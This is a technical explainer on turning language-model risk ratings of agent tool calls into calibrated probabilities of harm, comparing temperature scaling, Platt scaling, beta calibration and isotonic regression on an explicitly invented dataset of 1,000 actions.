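# Choosing among Platt scaling, isotonic regression and temperature scaling for language-model risk scores

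## What does a language model's risk rating mean, and what can recalibration add?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses each action and carries it out through software tools, such as sending an email, deleting a file or paying an invoice. Because some actions do damage, a common safeguard is to have a language model rate the risk of each proposed action so that a person or a rule can stop the riskiest ones. The *risk rating* is the number or category the model returns, before any correction.

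When a language model rates an action's risk at 0.9, the chance of harm is usually not 90%. To recalibrate the ratings, someone collects past actions, labels each one harmful or harmless, and fits a *recalibration map*, a function that turns a rating into a probability of harm. Three kinds of map are widely used. Temperature scaling stretches or shrinks the ratings with a single fitted number, Platt scaling fits a slope and an intercept, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the rating rises.

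The problem is much older than language models. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces it to weather forecasting and reprints a 1920 table comparing 123 rain forecasts with the rain that followed.

### Where ratings come from

The most direct way to get a risk score from a language model is to ask for a number. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, gave models a description of a survey respondent and asked for the probability, between 0 and 1, that the person earned more than $50,000 a year. If the model is instead given a tool call and asked for the probability that it causes a harm, the answer is a stated risk rating.

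A rubric produces a category instead. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) uses five labels for an agent's tool calls, from "Certain No Risk" (scored 3) to "Likely Severe Risk" (scored 0). Higher scores mean lower risk, so anyone using them as risk ratings has to reverse them first. "Likely Mild Risk" and "Possible Severe Risk" both score 1, so the scale mixes an outcome's severity with its likelihood.

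A risk score can also be computed from the probabilities behind the written answer. A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every candidate token. If the model is given two options, A for "risky" and B for "safe", the score is P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)). With 0.42 on A and 0.28 on B, the score is 0.60. Cruz and colleagues ran each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, because the order biases the answers. The method suits single-token answers and depends on which probabilities the vendor exposes. When *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) appeared, ChatGPT's interface gave probabilities for at most the top five tokens, and Gemini's gave none.

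An answer-token score is the probability that the model writes a certain word. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* cites earlier work suggesting that token probabilities may roughly match how often each answer would appear if someone sent the same query many times. If so, a score of 0.60 means that the model would answer "risky" about six times in ten when asked the same question about the same action. The proportion of such actions that do harm may be different, and it can only be measured from outcomes.

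A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities are also not interchangeable. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that either can match observed rates when the other does not. A recalibration map fitted on stated confidence therefore may not work on token probabilities from the same model.

### A 0 to 1 scale that measures impact

Often the prompt never requests a probability at all. A clear case comes from Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, who built a system that limits the total risk an agent may run up over a task. Part of it is a language model that scores each tool call. The prompt supplies the tool's name, its arguments and some extracted features, and calls for a level, a score between 0 and 1, and a reason. The scale reads as follows:

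| Level | Score | What the prompt's wording describes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.0–0.3 | safe operations, minimal potential impact |
| Medium | 0.3–0.6 | moderate risk, possible internal or external impact |
| High | 0.6–0.85 | significant potential consequences |
| Critical | 0.85–1.0 | highly risky or dangerous, severe impact |

Every line grades how large the effect could be, without specifying how often harm follows, what counts as harm, or over what period. A scheduled payroll transfer moves a lot of money and is hard to reverse, so a model that follows the wording could score it 0.9 even if such transfers go wrong once in ten thousand times. That score would be a correct answer to the prompt but far too high as a probability of harm.

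The prompt can also include a level suggested by keyword rules, under which two matches with words such as "transfer" or "delete" are enough for "critical". If the model follows that suggestion, its rating partly reflects the number of keyword matches. Reading the system's 0.9 as a 90% chance of harm would therefore be a mistake, though not one that Pan and colleagues make. They combine the score with a rule-based cost, count the result against a budget, and don't present the score as a chance of harm.

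### What recalibration needs

Turning such a score into a probability requires details the prompt left out, starting with a definition of the harm. The definition has to be specific enough that two people can check it and mostly agree, such as "the action sends customer data to an address outside the company" rather than "risky". *ProbGuard* (2026), for instance, defines risk as the probability of a specific event, an unsafe response from a language model.

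Every action in the fitting data then needs a yes/no label for that harm. *CORA* (2026), which covers agents that operate phone apps, labels each proposed action 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Actions that a guard blocked are harder to label because they have no outcome, so someone must judge whether the harm would have occurred. These labelled actions form the *calibration set*, which has to stay separate from the test set.

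The last requirement is that the calibration set reflect the *base rate*, the share of actions that are harmful in the population where the score will be used, or that the difference be corrected for. Cruz and colleagues note that a score can't in general be calibrated to several populations at once, which soon becomes a problem for agents. An action by an agent that summarises documents and one by an agent that administers servers may both be rated 70 but have very different chances of harm.

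### A running example

The table below uses invented data on 1,000 proposed actions. Each action has a label and a language model's risk rating of 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 out of 100.

| Rating | Actions | Harmful | Observed harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| 30 | 250 | 3 | 1.2% |
| 50 | 150 | 1 | 0.7% |
| 70 | 120 | 6 | 5.0% |
| 90 | 80 | 10 | 12.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |

The base rate of harm is 2%, but the ratings average 34.6% when read as probabilities, about seventeen times the base rate. Even at a rating of 90, the harm rate is only 12.5%.

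A score is *calibrated* if, among all actions that receive probability p, a fraction p turn out harmful. The ratings are badly miscalibrated, failing this test at every level. *Discrimination* is a separate property that describes how well the score ranks harmful actions above harmless ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. Counted this way, the harmful action scores higher in 16,860 of the 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs here, so the AUROC is 0.86. Random scores would give about 0.5, so the ratings rank actions rather well.

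A forecast can also be perfectly calibrated but useless. Assigning a probability of 2% to all 1,000 actions matches the rate of harm, since exactly 2% of them are harmful, but it doesn't separate harmful actions from harmless ones. Calibration alone is therefore a poor target. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about constant forecasts in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*.

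The *logit* of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1−p)). A rating of 90, read as a probability of 0.9, has odds of 9 to 1 and a logit of ln 9 = 2.20, while the observed 12.5% has odds of 1 to 7 and a logit of −1.95. The sigmoid function, 1/(1+e^−x), turns a logit back into a probability. Temperature scaling works on the logit, and Platt scaling can too, because shifting or stretching a logit can't push the probability below 0 or above 1.

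*Log loss* is the average penalty over all actions, where a forecast probability of harm p is penalised by −ln(p) if the action is harmful and −ln(1−p) if it is harmless. For a harmless action, a forecast of 0.9 gives a penalty of −ln(0.1) = 2.30, and a forecast of 0.02 gives −ln(0.98) = 0.02. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with harm as 1 and no harm as 0. The same two forecasts give penalties of 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.02² = 0.0004. Both penalties are lowest, in expectation, for the true probabilities, so forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting a higher or lower probability than they believe.

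### What a better probability buys

Probabilities matter here because they determine which actions get reviewed. Suppose reviewing a harmless action costs 1 unit and missing a harmful one costs 24. Silva Filho and colleagues give the best threshold for a calibrated score as the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of one false alarm and one miss, which here is 1/25, or 4%. Any action scored above 4% goes to a reviewer. The next table applies this rule to the invented data, assuming that reviewers stop every harmful action sent to them.

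| Forecast | Brier score | Log loss | Actions sent to review | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rating ÷ 100 | 0.178 | 0.539 | 1,000 | 980 |
| Constant 2% | 0.0196 | 0.098 | 0 | 480 |
| Observed rate at each rating | 0.0184 | 0.076 | 200 | 280 |

With raw ratings, even the lowest counts as 10%, so every action clears the threshold and reviewers see them all. With the constant forecast, they see none. With the observed rates, they see the 200 actions rated 70 or 90, which include 16 of the 20 harmful ones. That last row overstates how well the method would do on new actions, because the rates were calculated from the same labels used to score them. A map fitted on one set of actions will do somewhat worse on the next.

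A team that looks only at the Brier score could easily mistake a useless forecast for a good one. In the Brier column, a constant forecast that finds no harm scores 0.0196, against 0.0184 for forecasts that cut the cost by 200 units. A decomposition by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, which Lin and colleagues also describe, explains why the scores are so close. It splits the Brier score into a miscalibration term, minus a term for how far the groups' harm rates differ, plus a term fixed by the base rate. For the raw ratings, that is 0.1600 − 0.0012 + 0.0196. Recalibration can remove nearly all of the 0.1600, but with harm this rare, the useful part of the signal lowers the score by only 0.0012.

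A team with one fixed set of costs could make the same decisions without recalibration by searching the labelled data for the best cut-off on the raw rating, which in this case is somewhere between 50 and 70. But as Silva Filho and colleagues argue, the team would have to repeat the search whenever the costs or the mix of cases changed. With probabilities, if a miss costs 9 units instead of 24, the threshold moves to 10% and only the actions rated 90 go to review. *NEXUS* (2026) recalibrates a learned risk score for agent plans (not a language model's own rating) for the same reason, so that its thresholds correspond to observed rates of unsafe plans.

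A recalibration map that uses only the rating gives every action rated 90 the same score, so it cannot separate the 10 harmful actions in that group from the 70 harmless ones, which would require a better rater.

### How far real scores have missed

The invented ratings are only slightly exaggerated. Cruz and colleagues tested 17 models, all since superseded, on US census records, with 160,000 people in the main test set. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted and observed rates. On the income question, ECE ranged from 0.14 to 0.63 for answer-token scores and from 0.05 to 0.37 for stated numbers, compared with 0.33 for the invented table.

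Many of the same models ranked people well. The instruction-tuned Gemma 7B (the version trained to follow requests) had an answer-token error of 0.61 but an AUROC of 0.84. It ranked people better than a logistic regression trained on 1.5 million records, which had an error of 0.03. Recalibration can help most when a model ranks well but its probabilities are poorly calibrated, as here. When the researchers asked for a number instead of a letter, GPT-4o mini's error fell from 0.24 to 0.05, though its ranking got slightly worse, while the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B's error fell only from 0.27 to 0.25. Asking for a probability directly takes little effort and is worth trying before any fitting, but it doesn't reliably reduce the error.

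*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 31 datasets from finance, medicine and other fields. Median error was about 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B. Cruz and colleagues had mostly found instruction-tuned models overconfident, with answer-token scores crowded near 0 and 1. Ren and colleagues often found that scores on a given task were consistently too high or consistently too low, even where the ranking was good. A consistent shift is easier to correct than a distorted shape. They also found that performance varied widely between tasks drawn from the same dataset, which suggests that labels for one kind of harm won't validate ratings of another. Neither study tested ratings of agents' actions, and the income question had a base rate of roughly 37%, far above 2%.

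More recent work tests how models interpret and use the likelihood words that rubrics depend on. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, had 19 models assign numbers to eleven expressions and compared the answers with a benchmark that pools 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the right order but mostly gave them higher numbers than people do. They rated "possible" at about 51 on a 100-point scale, against 37 for people. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, had nine models choose a likelihood word for simulated predictions. GPT-5.4 was close to expert usage, with an average error of 0.08 on a 0 to 1 scale, compared with 0.24 to 0.41 for seven of the others. All nine tended to overstate the likelihood.

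So a rubric that uses "possible" and "likely" may bias ratings upward even before the model considers a particular action, and the size of the bias depends on the model. Both experiments tested vocabulary and had no real outcomes to check against, so a team can't use either one to correct its own ratings. A team that changes its rater model needs to refit the recalibration on labelled actions, even if the rubric's wording stays the same.

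## How do temperature scaling and Platt scaling work, and which errors can each correct?

Both methods read a rating as a number r between 0 and 1, so a rating of 90 becomes 0.9. They take its logit, put the logit through a straight-line formula, and use the sigmoid function, written σ, to turn the result back into a probability p:

- Temperature scaling: p = σ(logit(r) / T), where T is greater than 0
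- Platt scaling: p = σ(a · logit(r) + b)

With T = 2, temperature scaling takes the square root of the odds, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1 and a rating of 0.9 drops to 0.75. A rating of 0.1 rises to 0.25. A T below 1 pushes ratings towards 0 and 1. In Platt scaling, the slope a corresponds to 1/T. Platt scaling also has an intercept b, which temperature scaling lacks, that multiplies every action's odds by the same factor, e^b. With a = 1 and b = −4, the odds shrink by a factor of about 55, and a rating of 0.9 becomes 0.14.

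Temperature scaling can correct ratings that are too far from 50% or too close to it, on both sides. Platt scaling can also correct ratings that are too high or too low throughout, which is the main problem when harm is rare.

### Where the methods come from

Platt (1999) wanted probabilities from support vector machines, which are classifiers that output unbounded scores. He trained the classifier first and then fitted a sigmoid curve to its scores.

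*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) introduced temperature scaling, a one-parameter variant of Platt scaling, for image and document classifiers that were overconfident in their top answer. For a 110-layer network that sorted pictures into 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. Results like these made temperature scaling a default choice, but they concern the probability that the network's chosen class is correct, which is a different quantity from the probability that an action does harm.

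Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the formula for calibration. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces it to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox, who used it to test whether two-outcome forecasts were calibrated. For calibrated forecasts, the best T is 1. The temperature setting on language models uses the same formula, but users choose that T by hand to control how varied the text is, whereas in calibration T is fitted to the labels.

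### Fitting by log loss

To fit either map, a team searches for the values that give the lowest log loss on the calibration set. Write y for the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and z for the logit of the rating. At the best a and b, Platt scaling satisfies two equations, summed over all labelled actions:

- Σ (y − p) = 0
- Σ z (y − p) = 0

The first equation makes the average forecast equal the share of harmful actions in the calibration set, and the second sets the slope. Temperature scaling has no intercept, so its fit satisfies only the second equation, and its average forecast can differ from that share.

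Lin, Lin and Weng (2007), in *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, prove that Platt's problem is convex, so a search for the best fit can't get stuck at a false minimum. Mattei and Loureiro prove the same for temperature scaling. They also show that a single best T exists as long as at least one labelled action is on the wrong side of 50%, such as a harmless action rated 70. If no action is, a smaller T always lowers the log loss, which pushes the forecasts towards exactly 0 and 1. They think this would usually happen because the calibration set is too small, and one of their remedies is to forbid any T below 1.

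Platt's original code can take the logarithm of zero, so anyone writing an implementation from scratch is better off not copying it. On one of the two datasets that Lin, Lin and Weng tried, Platt's code averaged 589 overflow errors per fit, and their rewritten version produced none. Platt wrote his sigmoid as 1/(1+exp(Af+B)), where f is the score, so A and B have the opposite signs to a and b here.

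### Why temperature scaling can't reach low probabilities

A rating of 0.5 has a logit of 0, which is still 0 after dividing by any positive T, so the forecast stays at 0.5. Ratings above 0.5 have positive logits, which remain positive after the division, so their forecasts stay above 0.5.

If every action in a calibration set has a rating above 0.5 and fewer than half are harmful, temperature scaling can't calibrate the ratings. The average forecast stays above 50% for every T, but calibrated forecasts must average to the base rate. With a base rate of 2%, the average forecast is more than 48 percentage points too high. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) proves this limit for a model's stated confidence in its answers and identifies Platt scaling's intercept as the parameter that temperature scaling lacks. Shen also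 found models that reach this limit in practice.

Real risk ratings usually fall on both sides of 50, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the running example, the best T is about 1.22. It turns the five ratings into forecasts of 14.1%, 33.3%, 50%, 66.7% and 85.9%, while the observed harm rates range from 0% to 12.5%. The average forecast rises from 34.6% to 36.3%, because a T above 1 moves forecasts towards 50% and most of the actions start below 50%. Log loss falls only from 0.539 to 0.535, whereas a constant forecast of 2% scores 0.098.

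Changing T wouldn't fix this. The logits of 10% and 90% are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the forecasts for an action rated 10 and an action rated 90 add up to 1 at any T, as do those for 30 and 70. Each of the 80 actions rated 90 can be paired with one rated 10, and each of the 120 rated 70 with one rated 30. These 200 pairs contribute 200 to the sum of the forecasts, and the 150 actions rated 50 contribute another 75, for a total of 275. The remaining 450 actions all have forecasts above zero, so the average over all 1,000 actions is always above 27.5%, nearly fourteen times the base rate.

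With the 4% threshold from the earlier cost example, all 1,000 actions go to a reviewer after temperature scaling, as they did with the raw ratings.

Platt scaling on the same data gives a ≈ 1.03 and b ≈ −4.12. For an action rated 90, the calculation is 1.028 × 2.197 − 4.120 = −1.862, and σ(−1.862) is 13.4%. The forecasts for the five ratings are about 0.2%, 0.7%, 1.6%, 3.7% and 13.4%. Multiplying each forecast by the number of actions at that rating and adding the results gives 20, the actual number of harmful actions. Log loss falls to 0.078.

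Almost all of the correction comes from the intercept, which is about 13 standard errors from zero. The slope has a standard error of about 0.19 and is statistically indistinguishable from 1. This invented rater spaces its ratings about right but sets them far too high.

### Platt's smoothed targets

When there are few harmful actions, a fit to the plain labels 1 and 0 can produce overconfident forecasts. Suppose a calibration set contains three harmful actions, all rated 90, and every harmless action is rated 10. The log loss keeps falling as the slope grows, so the forecast at 90 approaches 100% on the evidence of three cases.

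Platt's remedy was to replace the labels with softer targets. With N₊ harmful and N₋ harmless actions, the targets are:

- (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) for a harmful action
- 1 / (N₋ + 2) for a harmless one

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the success rate after N₊ successes in N₊ tries, assuming all rates were equally likely beforehand. With three harmful actions, the target is 4/5, or 0.8, so the forecast at 90 in that example reaches only 80%. With 20 harmful actions, the target is 21/22, or about 0.955.

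Mattei and Loureiro link the softer targets to Platt's fitting his sigmoid on the same data that had trained the classifier. A team that recalibrates a language model's ratings normally doesn't have that problem, because nobody trained the model on the calibration set. But having only three harmful actions is still a danger, and the softer targets help with that too.

Smoothing the targets makes little difference in the running example. The slope falls to about 0.96, and the forecast at 90 goes from 13.4% to 12.6%. Smoothing also makes the average forecast match the average smoothed target instead of the base rate, which raises it slightly. With 3 harmful actions out of 150, the average forecast is 2.26% instead of 2.0%. With 20 out of 1,000, it is 2.01%. This slight overestimate is worth accepting to keep the slope finite, but a team that compares average forecasts with observed rates should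 know that smoothing causes the gap.

### Ratings of 0 and 100, and the other Platt scaling

A rating of 100 becomes r = 1 and a rating of 0 becomes r = 0, and neither has a finite logit. The standard fix is to clip these values to just inside the range. Such extreme ratings are not rare. In Shen's experiments with eleven small models on two tasks, the median stated confidence was always between 0.80 and 1.00.

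The choice of clipping value can matter a lot. Under the Platt map from the running example, a rating of 100 becomes 65% if the team clips at 0.99, 79% at 0.995 and 95% at 0.999. The choice matters less if the calibration set contains many ratings of 100, because the fitted a and b will then shift to suit the clipping value. For whole-number ratings from 0 to 100, clipping at 0.005 and 0.995 is sensible because it keeps 100 above 99 without placing them far apart in log-odds. The team should fix the clipping values before fitting and use the same ones in deployment.

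A second version of Platt scaling fits p = σ(w·r + v) to the raw rating r, so it needs no logit and therefore no clipping. This is closer to what Platt did with his classifier's scores. The two versions share a name but are different families of curves. In the raw version, each extra ten points of rating multiplies the odds by the same amount, whereas in the logit version, going from 90 to 99 changes the odds by a larger factor than going from 50 to 90.

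Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, used the raw version on boosted decision trees, a method that combines many small models. The trees' scores run from 0 to 1 but avoid both ends, so the right correction is an S-shaped curve that pushes them outwards. Even in a letter-recognition task where only 3% of cases were positive, this correction cut log loss from 0.098 to 0.038.

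Silva Filho and colleagues criticise Platt scaling because its S-shaped curve can't make overly extreme scores less extreme, and because it distorts scores that are already calibrated. Both criticisms apply when Platt scaling is fitted to the raw scores. If it is fitted to their logits instead, a slope a below 1 makes extreme scores less extreme, and a = 1 with intercept b = 0 leaves the scores unchanged. When an experiment reports that Platt scaling failed on an overconfident model, it therefore helps to check which version was used.

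### One parameter fewer, one parameter more

Since the slope in the running example is so close to 1, a team could fix it there and fit only the intercept:

p = σ(logit(r) + b)

This intercept-only correction has one parameter, like temperature scaling, but it shifts all forecasts by the same amount on the logit scale instead of changing their spacing. Fitting sets the intercept b so that the average forecast equals the base rate. For the invented data, b ≈ −4.09, which divides all the odds by about 60. This would also be a natural first correction to try on the tasks where Ren and colleagues found scores that were consistently too high or too low.

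The same correction can adjust a fitted map when the base rate changes. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm after seeing a rating equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by how much more likely that rating is for a harmful action than for a harmless one. If that factor stays the same, a new base rate multiplies all the odds by the same number. When the base rate falls from 2% to 1%, the odds shrink by a factor of 0.495, and the forecast of 13.4% for a rating of 90 becomes 7.1%. But if the new harmful actions are of a kind that the rater tends to miss, the factor has changed, and detecting that requires fresh labels.

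Beta calibration goes the other way and adds a third parameter. Silva Filho and colleagues, some of whom developed it, derive it by assuming that the scores of each class follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. On the logit scale the formula is:

logit(p) = a₁ ln(r) − a₂ ln(1−r) + c

If a₁ and a₂ are equal, this is Platt scaling on the logit. If they differ, the curve can bend differently at low and high ratings.

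Platt scaling can't fit a curve that levels off at the top. For example, a rater might give nearly every command containing the word "delete" a rating above 90, so that the highest ratings carry little extra information. If the true odds of harm are 0.05 × r², where r is the rating divided by 100, the harm rates at ratings of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 are about 0.05%, 0.45%, 1.2%, 2.4% and 3.9%, and the rate at 100 is only 4.8%. Between neighbouring ratings in that list of five, the slope on the logit scale falls from 1.63 to 1.21, 0.79 and 0.37. Platt scaling uses one slope for the whole range, and if that slope is positive, its forecast approaches 100% as the rating approaches 100. Beta calibration fits this curve exactly, with a₁ = 2, a₂ = 0 and c = ln 0.05.

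The table shows what each map does with the running example, using plain labels instead of smoothed targets. The last column is the forecast for a rating of 99, which never occurs in the data.

| Map | Fitted numbers | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed harm rate | none | 0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 5.0% | 12.5% | no data |
| Intercept only | b = −4.09 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 3.8% | 13.1% | 62% |
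| Platt on the logit | a = 1.03, b = −4.12 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 3.7% | 13.4% | 65% |
| Platt on the raw rating | w = 5.51, v = −6.89 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 12.6% | 19% |
| Beta calibration | a₁ = 1.72, a₂ = 0.64, c = −3.23 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 4.4% | 12.6% | 42% |

All four maps have a log loss of 0.078, so the labels give almost no reason to prefer one. But with the review threshold at 4%, actions rated 70 go through under the first two maps and go to a reviewer under the other two. Reviewing them gives a total cost of 280 units on this data, against 310 for letting them through. That isn't good evidence for the second pair, because only six of the 120 actions rated 70 were harmful, too few to tell whether their true rate of harm is above or below 4%.

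The maps disagree much more at a rating of 99, where their forecasts range from 19% to 65%, because each extends its own curve into a region without labels. If the deployed model sometimes answers 99, the calibration set needs some actions with that rating.

### When temperature scaling is still the right tool

Temperature scaling works when the ratings are too extreme or too close to 50% but have no overall offset. A team can check this by fitting Platt scaling first and looking at the intercept, b. If b is close to zero compared with its standard error, dropping it loses little and makes the remaining parameter easier to estimate. The team should run this check on actions with the base rate it expects in deployment. On a benchmark where half the actions are harmful, the offset can be near zero and temperature scaling can look excellent, but the same map will give probabilities that are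 far too high where only 2% of actions are harmful.

The other good use is for confidence in a verdict, such as when a guard model labels each action harmful or harmless and the team wants to know how often the label is right. In the running example, a rating above 50 counts as a verdict of "harmful" and a rating below 50 as "harmless". This leaves out the 150 actions rated exactly 50. The confidence in a verdict is 0.9 for ratings of 10 and 90, and 0.7 for ratings of 30 and 70.

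| Ratings | Verdicts | Correct | Confidence before | Confidence after, T = 1.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 90 | 480 | 85.4% | 90% | 85.9% |
| 30 and 70 | 370 | 68.4% | 70% | 66.7% |

Temperature scaling does well by this measure, even though T is the same 1.22 that left the average harm forecast at 36%. The accuracy figures combine two very different groups. All 400 "harmless" verdicts at a rating of 10 are right, but only 10 of the 80 "harmful" verdicts at a rating of 90 are, for a combined accuracy of 85.4%. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that confidence calibration is a weaker property than calibration for each outcome, and that later researchers have not always appreciated the difference.

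A reviewer who sees "harmful, 86% confident" will read it as an 86% chance of harm, when the observed rate is 12.5%. Temperature scaling is fine for estimating how often a guard's verdicts are correct overall, but estimating the probability that a flagged action does harm requires a calibration map with an intercept.

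## How does isotonic regression work, and why does it overfit when harmful actions are rare?

Platt scaling and beta calibration fit two or three parameters in a fixed formula. Isotonic regression instead considers every function in which the probability never falls as the rating rises, and picks the one closest to the labels. It can therefore fit a harm rate that levels off at high ratings, which Platt scaling on the logit can't. But a few hundred harmless actions at the low end are enough to make it forecast exactly 0% there, and this happens easily when only 2% of actions are harmful.

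### Pooling adjacent violators

Write rᵢ for the rating of action i, yᵢ for its label and pᵢ for the probability it will receive. Isotonic regression solves a least-squares problem:

minimise Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)², subject to pᵢ ≤ pⱼ whenever rᵢ ≤ rⱼ

Two actions with the same rating must get the same probability, because the condition applies in both directions. The sum that isotonic regression minimizes is the Brier score multiplied by the number of actions, so no other non-decreasing map has a lower Brier score on the calibration set. Wüthrich and Ziegel (2023), in *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio*, point out that the solution is the same for a family of penalties that includes log loss, so a team doesn't have to choose between the Brier score and log loss before fitting.

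The usual way to find the solution is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which dates from the 1950s:

1. Group the actions by rating and work out each group's harm rate.
2. Look for two neighbouring groups where the lower rating has the higher harm rate. Merge them into one block and give the block its combined rate.
3. Compare the new block with its neighbours on both sides and merge again if the order is still broken. Stop when the rates no longer fall anywhere.

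In the running example, only one pair of ratings is out of order. Three of the 250 actions rated 30 were harmful (1.2%), compared with one of the 150 rated 50 (0.67%). Isotonic regression merges the two groups into one block with 4 harmful actions in 400, or 1%.

| Step | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed harm rates | 0% | 1.2% | 0.67% | 5% | 12.5% |
| After pooling 30 and 50 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 5% | 12.5% |

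The algorithm stops there because the 1% is higher than the 0% below it and lower than the 5% above it. If 6 of the 400 actions rated 10 had been harmful, their rate of 1.5% would have exceeded the new block's 1%, and the algorithm would have merged a second time, giving all 800 actions a rate of 10/800, or 1.25%.

A plateau is a range of ratings that share one probability. Each plateau's probability is the harm rate of the calibration actions on it, so the forecasts add up to 0 + 4 + 6 + 10 = 20, the number of harmful actions. Log loss on the calibration set is 0.076, slightly below the 0.078 of the four fitted curves in the previous section. Isotonic regression had more freedom to match these particular labels, so its lower loss here is not evidence that it is the better method.

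The least-squares problem also doesn't determine the value for a rating that never occurred in the calibration set. A rating of 60 could get anything from 1% to 5%, the fitted values of the neighbouring ratings. Wüthrich and Ziegel use the midpoint for prediction, which here gives 3%, and a step to interpret the fit. With a review threshold of 4%, a step just above 50 would send an action rated 60 to a reviewer, because it assigns 5%, but the midpoint wouldn't. A team should check which rule its software follows.

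### Why the bottom plateau is exactly zero

Isotonic regression assigns a probability of 0 to every action rated below the lowest-rated harmful one. In the running example, these are the 400 actions rated 10, or 40% of the data.

Four hundred harmless actions are decent evidence that harm is rare at this rating, but they don't show that it never happens. If the true rate were 0.75%, all 400 actions would still be harmless about 5% of the time. If it were 0.2%, roughly what Platt scaling gives, all 400 would be harmless 45% of the time. With only these labels, we can hardly distinguish a rate of 0.2% from zero.

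The two forecasts have very different consequences, though, because a harmful action with a forecast of 0 has an infinite log loss. At a true rate of 0.2%, another 400 actions rated 10 would have a 55% chance of including at least one harmful action, and just one would make the average log loss of the whole test set infinite. *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (Vovk, Petej and Fedorova, 2015) makes the general argument that if new scores sometimes fall below every calibration score, and such cases are sometimes positive, a large enough test set will almost certainly produce an infinite loss.

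A forecast of 0 can lead to bad decisions as well as a poor log loss, even though the Brier score barely differs between forecasts of 0 and 0.2%. Suppose a miss carries a loss of 10,000 units, because the action could wipe a production database, and reviewing a harmless action carries a loss of 1. The threshold for review is then about 0.01%. If the true rate at a rating of 10 is 0.2%, each unreviewed action carries an expected loss of 20 units, so these actions are worth reviewing. But a forecast of exactly 0 keeps them below the review threshold, however large the loss from a miss.

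### Why the top plateau is too high

At the high end, the fit tends to overestimate the true rate. The forecast at 90 is based on 10 harmful actions out of 80, and the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 22%. That uncertainty would affect any method, but isotonic regression adds its own bias when the ratings are finely spaced, because of how it chooses where the top plateau starts.

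The top plateau's value is the highest harm rate in any run of actions that ends at the highest-rated one. Choosing the highest rate favours runs that contain more harmful actions by chance. Suppose the rater had given those 80 actions 80 different ratings, with no real difference in risk among them. The correct forecast would still be about 12.5% for all of them, but the top plateau would come out at 25% or higher half of the time and at 50% or higher a quarter of the time. It would come out at 100% whenever the top-rated action happened to be harmful, which is one time in eight.

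The zero plateau would also grow. If the 250 actions rated 30 had 250 different ratings, again with no real difference in risk, on average about 62 of them would be rated below all three harmful actions in the group. Isotonic regression would then forecast a risk of 0 for those 62 instead of 1.2%.

Wüthrich and Ziegel encountered overfitting at the top of the range in insurance data. They fitted a neural network to the sizes of 683 claims on Swedish motorcycle policies, then used isotonic regression to reduce its predictions to 23 plateaus. A single large claim determined the highest one. They warn that the method tends to overfit at both the lower and upper boundaries, because new data often don't support such extreme estimates. They merged the top two plateaus by hand, which left 22. Claim sizes aren't yes/no labels, but the same mechanism applies. Isotonic regression can correct an odd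 value in the middle by pooling it with its neighbours, but an unusually high value at the top already satisfies the order constraint, so it isn't pooled.

### What limits the overfitting

With K different ratings, there can be at most K plateaus, so five ratings give at most five probabilities. The running example has four. The top plateau includes every action with the highest rating, so here it contains at least 80 cases, whereas with finer ratings it could contain only one. This doesn't protect against overfitting if the highest rating is rare. If the model answered 100 only twice and one of those actions was harmful, the forecast at 100 would be 50%.

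Scores computed from token probabilities, by contrast, give nearly every action its own value. Even then, the number of plateaus stays well below the number of actions. In *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) prove that with yes/no labels on n actions, the maximum grows like 0.88 × n^(2/3), or about 88 plateaus for 1,000 actions. They suspect from simulations that real data produce far fewer, growing only like n^(1/3). When harm is rare, a simple count gives a tighter limit than their maximum. Every plateau above zero needs at least one harmful action, so 20 harmful actions allow at most 21 plateaus, including one at zero. Isotonic regression can still overfit within that limit, because many of those plateaus could depend on one harmful action each.

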